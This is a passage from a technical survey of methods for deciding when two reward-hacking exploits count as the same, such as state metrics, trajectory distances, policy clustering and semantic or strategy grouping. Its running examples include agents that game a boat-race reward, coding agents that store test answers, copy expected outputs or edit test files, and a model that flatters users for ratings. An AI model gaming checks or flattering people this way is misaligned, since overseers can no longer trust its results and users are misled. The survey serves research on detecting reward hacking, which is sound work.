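and its only solution is d = 0. The metric classes the exploit and the honest work as the same state.

Under the intended objective, the exploit earns a reward of 0 per step and the honest work earns 1. The equation is then d = 1 + 0.9d, so 0.1d = 1 and d = 10. This is the largest distance possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ferns and colleagues suggest weighting the two terms by 1 − γ and γ, which rescales the distance of 10 to 1 but leaves a distance of 0 unchanged.

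The contrast is sharper without a discount (γ = 1). The proxy equation becomes d = d, which any number satisfies, but the game of Zurek and colleagues gives a distance of 0 because the challenger can never force a positive payoff. Under the intended rewards, the challenger collects 1 at every step forever, so the distance is infinite.

The same thing happens in more realistic settings. Suppose each state has two parts, x and h, where h records whether the work is honest. If neither the proxy reward nor the next x depends on h, any two states with the same x are at distance zero. The metric ignores h as it would ignore noise, which is an advantage in other settings. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves that the metric gives distance zero to two observations that differ only in noise, such as images of the same robot against different backgrounds.

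A distance based on a flawed reward can still separate an exploit from intended behaviour. A boat that races as intended crosses the finish line and then earns nothing more, while a boat in the lagoon continues to score. If the boat in the lagoon earned 1 per step, the distance between the two would be 10 even under the proxy, but that number would not show which boat was exploiting the reward.

The proxy can also mislead a detector that is only sorting exploits. In a 2020 version of the metric, Castro compared states only under the agent's actual policy, without taking a maximum over actions. If nothing is random, this distance is just the sum of the discounted differences in reward at each step:

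d = |r₀ − r₀′| + γ|r₁ − r₁′| + γ²|r₂ − r₂′| + …

If B3 and B5 receive the same rewards at the same times, the distance between them is zero, even though they use different flaws. B1 and B2 use the same flaw, but the distance between them is positive because B2 circles more slowly and receives its points at different times.

Computing the distance from the intended rewards separates honest work from exploits, but it can fail to separate one exploit from another. If two exploits of different flaws both earn an intended reward of 0 per step, the equation is d = 0 + 0.9d and their distance is zero, so all worthless behaviour falls into a single class. The approach is also impractical, because designers who could calculate the intended reward for every state would have trained the agent on it.

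### Irrelevant detail and learned metrics

A detector that does not use the reward needs another way to determine which differences matter. Raw distance includes every measurement, and in large states most of them may be irrelevant. Luo and colleagues tested agents on observations with 32 added noise measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. Between two independent draws, each of these adds 2 on average to the squared distance, for a total of 64. Two observations of the same situation are then about 8 apart. If the situations differ by one unit, the distance is about √65, or 8.06, so a threshold could not reliably separate the two cases.

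Researchers have tried to remove such noise by training a neural network so that distances between its embeddings approximate a bisimulation metric. DBC, a 2020 method by Zhang and colleagues, models the distribution of the next embedding as a bell curve, for which W has a simple formula. MICo, which Castro and colleagues published in 2021, avoids calculating W by pairing next states at random.

Random pairing takes little compute, but it can put a state at a positive distance from itself. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of two absorbing states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step and one that gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the two absorbing states are 10 apart. Two independent draws from the starting state reach different absorbing states half the time, so the starting state's distance from itself is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. A detector based on this distance could therefore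 fail to match a state with an exact copy of it.

Luo and colleagues compared five of these methods with two simpler ones in 370 combinations of task and noise, and found that DBC performed worst overall. They also trained embeddings on the metric alone, without the usual additional objectives. These embeddings filtered out some noise, but less than embeddings trained just to predict the next embedding, and the metric's own benefit was marginal. Some of the earlier success of learned metrics therefore probably came from other parts of the training.

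The theory is also still changing. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the conventional metric defines the difference in reward too imprecisely to represent some situations, and that the weights on present and future differences should adapt during training. Their revision improves the distance for a given reward, but the distance would still be zero in the example of the two absorbing states.

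### Exploits that are not in any one state

Even a perfect distance between states would not distinguish B4 from B1. During its one loop of the lagoon, the honest boat passes through the same kinds of states as B1 and gains reward in the same places. The exploit is repeating the loop, which can't be identified from any single state.

Adding history to the state, for example by recording how many times each target has already given reward, would put the boat's tenth circuit in a different state from its ninth, just as a language model's full text never recurs. Recording only whether a target has given reward before would work well, since B1, B2 and B3 gain nearly all their reward from targets that have, and B4 gains none from such targets. But someone would know to record this only if they had already found the flaw.

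A less demanding solution is to compare how much time each run spends in each state. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of its time spent in each state, or in each state-action pair. It is the visit counts F(s, a) of Skalse and colleagues, rescaled to add up to 1. One way to measure the distance between two occupancy measures is to take half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares, which ranges from 0 to 1.

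Suppose B1 spends all 200 steps of a run in the lagoon, and B4 spends 20 of its 200 steps there and the rest on the course. If the lagoon is one cell, the distance between them is 0.9. B2 also spends all its time in the lagoon, so its distance from B1 is 0.

Occupancy measures do not use the flawed reward, so they also avoid the problem with it. An agent that stays in the exploit state and one that stays in the honest state are at a distance of 1, whatever proxy reward each state gives. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the discounted returns of two policies at an occupancy distance of D differ by at most D/(1 − γ). This bound holds for any reward that depends only on the recorded states and actions, including an intended reward that nobody has written down. With γ = 0.9 and D = 0.1, the intended returns differ by at most 1, out of a possible 10.

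The discount factor γ needs to be chosen carefully, however. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (Yu, Burgess and colleagues, 2023) guides exploration with the *successor representation*, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state from a given starting state. If γ is 0.9, B4's 20 steps in the lagoon make up 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, of its discounted future from the moment it enters, so the detour looks much like B1. If γ is 0.99, they make up only 18 percent.

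Occupancy measures also discard the order of events. A coding agent might read a file of expected answers before writing its program, to copy them, or afterwards, to check its results. If the only states are "reading the answers" and "writing the program", both runs can have the same occupancy measure.

The remaining problem is B3. It never enters the lagoon, so its distance from B1 is 1, while the honest run B4 is only 0.9 from B1. Any threshold loose enough to group B3 with B1 would also include B4.

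*Successor features* can close this gap by replacing places with chosen features of what happens. If φ is a list of features at each step, the successor features are its expected discounted sum over the future:

ψ(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

Suppose the features are "hits a target that has already given reward" and "crosses the finish line again". B1, B2 and B3 score highly on the first, B5 scores highly on the second, and B4 scores zero on both. This sorts the boats correctly, but only because the features describe the two flaws.

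Learning the features from the reward does not solve this. The standard definition requires only that the reward be a weighted sum of the features, r = φ · w, and using the reward itself as the only feature, with a weight of 1, satisfies it. The successor feature is then the expected return, so comparing runs by it compares their scores and can group an honest run with a dishonest one.

### Results on the test cases

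The table compares exact matching with two versions of the rule on the five boat cases. The results depend on the assumptions that position matters much more than speed and heading, that the lagoon fits within the threshold and that the other locations are far away. Precision and recall are calculated over pairs of cases, and the true pairs are B1–B2, B1–B3 and B2–B3.

| Rule | Groups | Precision | Recall |
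|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | None | Undefined | 0 |
| Reward in nearby states | {B1, B2, B4}, {B3}, {B5} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Similar occupancy | {B1, B2}, {B3}, {B4}, {B5} | 1 | 1/3 |

Both versions merge B1 with B2 and treat repeated circuits of the lagoon as one exploit, which exact matching cannot do. Comparing nearby states also wrongly merges the honest run B4, but comparing occupancy does not. Neither version links B3 to the lagoon. Both separate B3 from B5, but only because they happen in different places, so a finish line next to B3's targets could cause a false merge.

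The assumption about position matters for B2. B1 and B2 head in opposite directions at every point in the lagoon, so a distance that weights heading as much as position could separate them.

For the coding cases, the closest equivalent is to compare short sequences of tokens, as Wang and colleagues do. This rule would probably separate C1 from C2, because they use different variable names and nearly every ten-token sequence in a chain of if-statements contains a variable name. It would also separate C3 from both, since a lookup in a data file has little text in common with a chain of if-statements. If C3 and C5 use the same few lines to read a table, the rule would group the exploit with the honest program.

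## Same movement: comparing and clustering trajectories

A boat that shuttles between two targets makes the same movement wherever the targets are. Comparing states misses this because it treats distant places as different situations. Comparing occupancy measures discards the order of events. Another rule is to count two exploits as the same if the agent behaves similarly over time.

This is close to how people recognise exploits. Someone who has watched one boat circle the lagoon would recognise a second boat doing the same at once, even if it circled more slowly. Turning this into a calculation is harder because two runs rarely have the same length or pace.

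### Aligning runs in time

Suppose one boat passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 along a channel. Another follows the same route but waits one step at the start, so its positions are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Comparing the first four positions one by one gives a total difference of 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) removes such differences in timing. It pairs every point of each run with at least one point of the other. The pairing must match start with start and end with end, and it can never go backwards. The DTW distance is the smallest total distance between paired points across all such pairings.

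An algorithm can find it by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of aligning the first i points of run P with the first j points of run Q. Then

D(i, j) = d(pᵢ, qⱼ) + min( D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) ).

For the two boats, with P down the side and Q along the top, the table is:

| | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
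| **2** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The distance, in the bottom right corner, is 0. The best alignment pairs the first boat's single 0 with both of the second boat's zeros, and matches 1, 2 and 3 with their equals.

The table has one entry for each pair of points, so comparing two runs of 1,000 steps takes a million entries. Comparing every pair among 1,000 such runs takes about half a trillion. Ergür and Khowala (2026) explain in *Approximating CDTW Distance of Piecewise Algebraic Curves* that faster approximations exist.

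Ergür and Khowala also point out that DTW violates the *triangle inequality*, the principle that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For example, let a = (0, 0, 0), b = (0) and c = (1). The distance is 0 from a to b and 1 from b to c, but 3 from a to c, because each of the three zeros has to pair with the 1. With an ordinary distance, two runs that are both within ε of a third are at most 2ε apart. DTW gives no such limit, so a cluster of runs that all resemble one central run can contain pairs that are very far apart.

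DTW distance also depends on the sampling rate. If two boats lie at anchor one metre apart, recording 100 positions for each boat gives a distance of 100, and recording 200 over the same period gives 200. A threshold chosen for one sampling rate would be wrong for another.

### The total gap or the largest gap

The *Fréchet distance* uses the largest gap between the two paths instead of the total. The usual illustration is a person walking a dog on a leash. Each follows one of the paths and can change speed but not turn back. The distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

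The Fréchet distance avoids the problem with recording frequency, but one unusual moment can determine the result. Suppose a wave pushes one boat 5 metres off its circle at one of 100 recorded moments, while another boat stays 5 metres outside the circle the whole time. Both are at a Fréchet distance of 5 from the original circle, but their DTW distances are about 5 and 500 respectively.

*(k, l)-Medians Clustering of Trajectories Using Continuous Dynamic Time Warping* (2020) proposes clustering with a compromise distance, which aligns the paths continuously, as the Fréchet distance does, but adds up the gap between them along the whole alignment. Ergür and Khowala describe it as the most robust of the three distances. It is also the hardest to calculate. When the gap between points is measured as straight-line distance, they can only approximate it, though to any accuracy the user chooses.

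None of these distances groups B1 with B2 on its own. Two boats that circle the same lagoon in opposite directions must be on opposite sides of it at some point, no matter how their speeds vary. The Fréchet distance between them is therefore the diameter of the circle, the largest possible for two boats on that circle.

A difference in the number of laps causes the same problem. If one boat completes 40 laps and another 41, the second has to gain a whole lap on the first, so at some moment they are on opposite sides. Their Fréchet distance is again the diameter, although both boats are doing the same thing.

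A designer can correct for these differences by cutting each run into single laps, allowing mirror images and moving every path to a common centre. But each correction removes information that could distinguish other cases. Cutting the runs into laps makes the one innocent loop in B4 match a lap of B1, and giving every path the same centre makes the shuttling in B3 match the shuttling in B5.

### Behaviour descriptors

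Another approach is to summarise each run in a few numbers and compare the summaries. This is standard in *quality-diversity* search, a family of methods that look for a varied set of good solutions. *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022) calls such a summary a *behavioural descriptor*. MAP-Elites, one of the most popular of these methods, divides the space of descriptors into a grid and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell. In effect, it treats all solutions in the same cell as the same behaviour.

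Whether two gaits count as the same depends on the descriptor someone chooses. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) describes the gait of a six-legged robot by the share of time that each leg touches the ground. Supplementary experiments tried several alternatives, including the tilt of the body, its displacement and the energy each leg used in five seconds. Two gaits with the same pattern of ground contact can use very different amounts of energy, so they would share a cell under the ground-contact descriptor but not under the energy descriptor.

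One possible descriptor for the boats is the share of time spent turning steadily in one direction. B1 and B2 would both score close to 1, whatever their speed and direction, so this descriptor groups them without any alignment. However, B3 and B5 would both score close to 0, so they would also share a cell.

A descriptor with more numbers would allow finer distinctions, but *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) notes that a descriptor space with many dimensions or irregular limits can be difficult to divide into cells. Some newer methods learn the descriptor by compressing recordings of behaviour into a few numbers. This saves the designer from choosing the features, but the compression determines which differences are kept.

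Game developers already search for varied exploits. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained a population of agents to score against the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of Electronic Arts' ice hockey game NHL 26. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single solution, so they extended it to find several. In one experiment, the agents found six scoring strategies similar to those that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The six strategies may exploit fewer than six weaknesses in the goalie. If it were slow to move sideways, for example, several of them could take advantage of that.

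### Clustering by policy

Two runs can also count as alike if the same policy produced them. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Du and Hu, 2026) presents two methods for grouping runs this way. The methods are for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, often produced by several policies.

Their objective uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how poorly one probability distribution Q approximates another distribution P:

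KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal. P is the distribution of the recorded runs, and Q is the distribution that a mixture of k learned policies would produce. The aim is to minimise the divergence by choosing the policies and assigning each run to one of them.

This simplifies a great deal. The probability of a run is the product of the environment's probabilities (how the boat drifts, for example) and the policy's probabilities for each action. Changing the clusters affects only the policy's part. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

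Σᵢ Σₜ log π_c(i)(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ),

where c(i) is the cluster of run i, and π_c(i) is the policy learned for that cluster. In words, each run should belong to the policy that best predicts its actions.

The first method, PG-Kmeans, works like k-means with policies in place of centres. It starts with random clusters and trains one policy to imitate the runs in each. It then moves each run to the policy that gives the run's actions the highest probability, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose a run has three actions, to which policy A gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and policy B gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The product is 0.648 for A and 0.225 for B, so the run goes to A. The process must stop because every round improves the objective and there are only finitely many ways to sort the runs.

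The other method, CAAE, trains a neural network to compress each whole run into a short vector. Training pulls the vector towards the nearest of k learned centres, while a second network learns to reconstruct the actions from the vector and the observations.

An earlier version of the paper, Hu, Wang and Du (2025), gives detailed scores using *normalised mutual information*, which is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the true policies and 1 if they match them exactly. The first four tasks use simulated robots, and each includes runs from a mediocre policy and an expert one. The others are small environments with three to five hand-designed strategies. The last column gives the score for k-means run on each run's total reward, which was not possible in the small environments because their reward was always zero.

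| Task | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Total reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | – |
| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | – |

The methods work very well when the policies behave differently throughout. HalfCheetah is a weak test, since total reward separates its two policies almost as well, but total reward can't explain the Ant result. The methods failed where the policies mostly agree. In Pathfollowing, the policies conflict only near the start, so one network can imitate all of them with little loss. Hu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between CAAE's training loss and its score on the two failed tasks, so a user without labels could not use the loss to tell a good clustering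 from a bad one.

Grouping runs by the policy that produced them can also be ambiguous. If policies never choose at random, two runs that take different actions in the same state conflict, because they cannot share a policy. Suppose run x takes action 1 in state 1, run y takes action 2 in state 1, and run z takes action 1 in state 2. Then z is compatible with both x and y, but x and y conflict, so compatibility is not transitive. Hu and colleagues show that several groupings can be equally valid, and that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. On open water, two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state, so hardly any runs conflict and a single complicated policy could have produced them all. The methods then rely on neural networks tending to choose similar actions in similar states.

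Even a perfect answer would identify policies rather than flaws. One policy could circle the lagoon in some runs and shuttle across the finish line in others, and clustering by policy would merge these different flaws. Two agents trained separately could both learn to circle the lagoon, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, and clustering by policy would split this one flaw in two.

### Clusters that people have to name

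Earlier work clustered pieces of runs and left people to interpret the result. In *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) studied an agent that had learned Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to gain enough energy to climb out of a valley. They ran the policy from 100 starting states and recorded 64 numbers from inside its neural network at each step. They reduced these to 13 with PaCMAP, a method that tries to preserve the local and overall structure of the data.

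Remman and Lekkas clustered the paths with TRACLUS, a 2007 algorithm that cuts each path into line segments where its direction changes sharply. It then groups the segments by density, using the distance between them, their offset along the path and the angle between them. They got 42 clusters in the reduced space and 17 when they used all 64 numbers. They preferred the 42 clusters because one of the 17 seemed to contain at least three kinds of behaviour, such as accelerating right and accelerating left. They had no independent labels and used their own knowledge of the task to say what the car was doing in each cluster. The clusters helped them find places where the policy acted inconsistently, which is different from finding a reward flaw.

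*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also divides runs into behaviours. In a grid world, it found separate clusters for crossing lava, exploring near a wall and approaching the goal. An agent might do any of these while performing the task as intended or as part of an exploit.

### Evidence on reward hacking in control tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of whether unusual behaviour reveals reward hacking. They used flawed proxy rewards to train policies of different sizes in simulations of road traffic and the response to COVID-19. One author labelled each policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous according to its true reward, and they dropped the ambiguous ones. A detector then had to identify the problematic policies, given a *trusted policy* that humans had checked.

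Their detectors ran the unknown policy and repeatedly compared its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same state. They measured the difference with either the Hellinger distance or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence. They then took the mean or the range of the differences over the run.

Pan and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rank a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing scores 50 percent. The mean Jensen–Shannon divergence scored 88.9 percent on one traffic task but 45.2 percent on the COVID task. The range of the Hellinger distance scored 88.1 percent on the COVID task but 57.1 percent on another traffic task. Every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these scores are imprecise,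 but they give little reason to trust any one measure of unusual behaviour.

This kind of detector also can't show whether two problematic policies are doing the same thing. It measures how far each is from the trusted policy, and two policies can be equally far from it in different directions.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, carried out a much larger study, with 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. They built one detector for each of six categories:

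- *Specification gaming:* the ratio of proxy reward to true performance moves away from its normal value.
- *Proxy optimisation:* the correlation between the proxy and the true reward falls.
- *Reward tampering:* the pattern of rewards over time is unusual.
- *Exploitation patterns:* the score is implausibly high or low.
- *Wireheading:* checksums or system calls show interference with the reward calculation.
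- *Objective misalignment:* sequences of three actions are improbable compared with normal behaviour.

Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found hacking in 21.3 percent. Against these labels, the combined detectors had a precision of 78.4 percent and a recall of 81.7 percent. If those rates held across all the labelled episodes, the system would catch about 375 of the 459 hacked episodes and wrongly flag about 100 others.

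Movement accounts for little of this success. Only the detector for objective misalignment is based on sequences of actions, and removing it lowered the F-measure from 0.800 to 0.787. Removing the detector for specification gaming lowered the F-measure to 0.758, but that detector requires the true reward.

Shihab and colleagues counted each of the other 13,091 episodes as hacked if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and do not use these episodes to measure accuracy. They also warn that results from simulations may be better than those from real systems. The categories are too broad to serve as exploit classes, since specification gaming includes both a boat that circles for points and a Tetris player that pauses to avoid losing.

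No study of control tasks appears to have measured how well clusters of trajectories match the reward flaws behind them. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) comes close in method. It clusters the trajectories of failed runs, in tasks such as parking a car, and calculates the purity of each cluster. But its labels record whether a failure came from training or from a new method of generating tests, not what caused it. Outside control tasks, *Hodoscope* (2026) found separate clusters of coding behaviour for different ways of cheating, such as changing the tests and adding special cases.

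The missing experiment looks feasible because researchers already plant flaws in control tasks. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) added a reward of 50 to a robot-arm task whenever the arm's tip stayed in a small region for 15 steps, and planted a different flaw in Ant.

### Why movement does not identify the flaw

Similar movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared flaw. B1 and B3 share a flaw but move differently, and B3 and B5 move similarly but have different flaws. Counting B3 as a separate problem from B1 would remove only the first counterexample.

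The same movement can be honest in one run and an exploit in another. The robot arm's intended task is to reach a target. If the target lies inside the region that gives the bonus, an arm doing the intended task goes there and stays, as an exploiting arm does. In the experiments, the agent typically discovered the exploit in this situation. Pan and colleagues found two exploits that both involve standing still but rely on different flaws. One is the blocked on-ramp in the traffic simulator. In the other, from the video game Riverraid, some agents used a simulator bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level, so it survived without moving. A descriptor that recorded only the share of time spent stationary would group these two exploits together.

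Even a better descriptor of movement would not sort every case correctly, because different maps can produce identical movement. Suppose one map has two reappearing targets and another has a finish line halfway between where those targets would be. A boat can make the same journey on both, and any descriptor calculated from its movement then has the same value for both runs. This is also true of a descriptor that a neural network learns from movement, because the network cannot recover information that its input does not contain.

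The descriptor therefore has to include something about the environment. Recording which objects the boat touches is enough to separate the targets from the finish line, but not to group B1 with B3 while excluding an honest racer, who also hits targets. As with states, that grouping requires recording whether a target has already given reward, which measures the flaw directly. The rule would then compare the events that led to the reward rather than the movement.

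Movement is more informative within one fixed environment. If two runs there pass through nearly the same states in the same order, they probably gain their reward in the same way. But a rule that depends on place cannot link B1 to B3. If the rule ignores place, any threshold loose enough to group B1 with B3 also groups B3 with B5, because B3 is closer in shape to B5 than to B1.

The table gives the results for the boats, assuming a threshold that allows only small differences in shape.

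| Rule | Groups | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole runs, keeping place and direction | None | Undefined | 0 |
| Whole runs, ignoring place and direction | {B1, B2}, {B3, B5}, {B4} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Single loops or shuttles, ignoring place and direction | {B1, B2, B4}, {B3, B5} | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The strictest version still improves on exact matching, because it can group two runs of B1 that differ only in timing and a little noise. But on these cases, comparing occupancy measures does better than any of the versions, with the same recall of 1/3 and no false merges.

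For a coding agent, the nearest thing to movement is the sequence of steps it takes, such as reading the task, writing a program and running the tests. C1, C2, C3 and C5 could all follow this sequence, while C4 has an additional step, editing the test file. The rule would then find all three matching pairs, but it would also put the honest program C5 in the same class as the exploits, so precision would be 1/2. If reading a data file counts as a separate step, the exploit C3 is grouped only with the honest program C5, and recall falls to 1/3.

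## Same meaning or strategy in language and code

Comparing the steps a coding agent takes ignores what it writes at each step. Another rule is to compare the content of two outputs, and to count them as the same exploit if they say or do the same thing. Two outputs can match in content at four levels:

- *Wording:* the texts are identical or share long stretches.
- *Meaning:* two answers assert the same things, or two programs carry out the same steps.
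- *Function:* two programs give the same output for every input.
- *Strategy:* two outputs follow the same general plan for getting the result.

Suppose three programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first adds each number in turn to a variable called "total". The second does the same but calls the variable "s". The third returns n(n + 1)/2. The first two differ only in wording. The third carries out different steps and follows a different plan, but it has the same function. For example, all three return 5,050 for n = 100.

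These levels do not form a single order from fine to coarse. Programs that carry out the same steps also have the same function, but programs with the same function can follow different strategies, as the third program does. Programs with different functions can also share a strategy, as when one returns memorised test answers for a sorting task and another does so for a tax calculation.

### Meaning by two-way entailment

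The best-developed method for comparing meanings comes from research on unreliable answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures how uncertain a language model is about a question. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads over more answers.

Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that names the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, although the total probability of answering Paris is now 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy gives 0.33, which they call the *semantic entropy*.

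To calculate it, they need to know which answers mean the same. They test this with *two-way entailment*, which counts two answers as matching if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. A smaller language model reads the question and both answers, and classifies the first answer's relation to the second as entailment, contradiction or neutral. It then does the same in the other direction. They labelled 300 answers by hand and found that the test was right 92.7 percent of the time on one set of questions and 95.5 percent on another.

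The same test can group reward exploits. Suppose a model's reward comes from users' ratings, and users rate praise highly. A user asks whether a weak business plan is ready for investors. In one run the model answers, "Yes, it's ready, and investors will love it." In another it answers, "Investors are going to love this plan. It's ready to go." The answers are worded differently, but each implies the other, so under the test they count as one piece of flattery.

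Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, build the clusters one answer at a time. They compare each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and start a new cluster if none matches. Checking one member is enough if matching is transitive. But matches judged by a classifier may not be transitive, just like matches within a distance threshold, so the clusters can depend on which answer comes first.

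Even a perfect entailment test can be too strict. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method counted them as different meanings, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking. Long passages are harder to compare because they make many claims and may agree on only some. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims, then compared answers about each one.

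Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured errors in standard tools for comparing meaning, using 1,000 pairs of answers for each test. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence saying the same. A general-purpose text embedding made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs in which one answer contradicted the other on the key fact, because the rest of the text was the same.

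To solve this, they trained an embedding model that takes both the question and the answer as input. The model learns to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect answers far from correct ones. This improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 comparisons across several methods and datasets.

This method would not work for reward exploits if the verifier supplied the labels. Every output that passed the tests would count as correct, so the embedding would learn to place legitimate solutions and exploits together. Bisimulation metrics have the same problem when they rely on a flawed reward.

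### What entailment misses

Suppose in a third run the model tells the same user, "Anyone who doubts this plan doesn't understand the market." This neither implies nor follows from the first two answers, so it gets its own cluster. But all three gain reward in the same way, by telling the user something pleasant regardless of whether it is true. Flattery about each new subject, such as a poem or a haircut, would form another cluster.

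Grouping answers by entailment can also merge an exploit with honest work. If the business plan were good, a model that had checked it carefully could also say that it was ready and that investors would love it. The answer alone does not show whether the model checked the plan or flattered the user.

Semantic entropy itself does not help find exploits. A model that flatters every user in the same way has a semantic entropy close to zero, which the method treats as a sign of reliability. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address models whose training has made them systematically misleading.

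### Programs with the same behaviour

For code, comparing function seems more objective than comparing meaning, because one can run two programs on the same inputs and check whether the outputs match. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they agree on all inputs, but a sample of inputs is often enough to show that two programs differ.

Whether two programs count as having the same function depends on the inputs used to compare them. Every program that passes a verifier's fixed set of tests matches a correct program on those inputs, whether it solves the task or stores the answers. New inputs separate the two, because a program with stored answers usually fails on a question it has not stored.

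But comparing programs on fresh inputs can also separate two that use the same exploit. One program with stored answers might return 0 for an unknown input, and another might crash. They would differ on almost every possible input, although they exploit the same flaw. Comparing input-output behaviour also cannot link exploits across tasks, because programs for different tasks are supposed to behave differently.

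### Grouping by strategy during training

Strategy seems closest to what people mean by "the same trick", and researchers already group outputs by strategy when training models for variety. Reinforcement learning tends to make a language model solve every problem by the same few methods, so several groups have tried rewarding it for using different ones. This requires a rule for when two attempts count as the same.

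*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger language model as a judge to group solutions by strategy. The model in training attempts a problem eight times, and the judge reads all the attempts at once. Its instructions are to separate solutions only if their overall strategies are completely distinct, and to ignore differences in sub-steps. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two attempts that use the quadratic formula belong in the same group even if they set out the algebra differently, while one that factors the expression into (x − 2)(x − 3) belongs in another.

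The training method then gives more weight to rare strategies. It multiplies each attempt's *advantage* by 1/fᵅ, where f is the number of attempts that use the same strategy and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the average for the whole group of attempts, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five attempts in a group succeed with the formula, one succeeds by factoring, and two fail by another method. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.58. With α = 1, the advantage of each formula solution falls to a fifth of that, about 0.12, while the factoring solution's stays at 0.58.

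The same arithmetic would apply if the sixth attempt copied the expected answer from a file. The verifier would mark it correct and the judge would mark it rare, so training would reinforce the exploit five times as strongly as each honest solution.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a test of how varied language models' answers are, counts two outputs as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names is therefore the same story. Zhang and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", though the term does not refer to what a program outputs. They labelled 1,100 pairs and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of the other 100.

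This definition would suit an engineer reviewing exploits. An engineer who has seen C1 learns nothing new from C2, but whether C3 adds anything depends on what they already know and plan to fix.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put this kind of classifier inside the training loop. For mathematics they trained a second classifier on labels from a language model rather than people, and it matched those labels 89 percent of the time. Under their labelling instructions, two solutions that share a general approach still count as different if they differ in intermediate steps crucial to the solution. Under Hu and colleagues' instructions, such steps are ignored and the same two solutions count as one strategy, although both papers say that they group solutions by strategy.

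*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains a model that chooses a strategy label for each attempt and then writes a program. Successful attempts earn one bonus for using a less common strategy and another if their programs run differently from others with the same label. For exploits, the labels would be the least reliable part of this method, because an agent that stores test answers may not label its program as doing so.

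### How reliable the groupings are

People can apply a definition of strategy fairly consistently. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge whether each of 80 pairs of correct mathematical solutions used the same approach. The annotators agreed on 64 pairs (80 percent). A GPT-5.2 judge agreed with the final labels on 85 percent of all pairs, and differed from the annotators on only two of the 64 pairs where they agreed.

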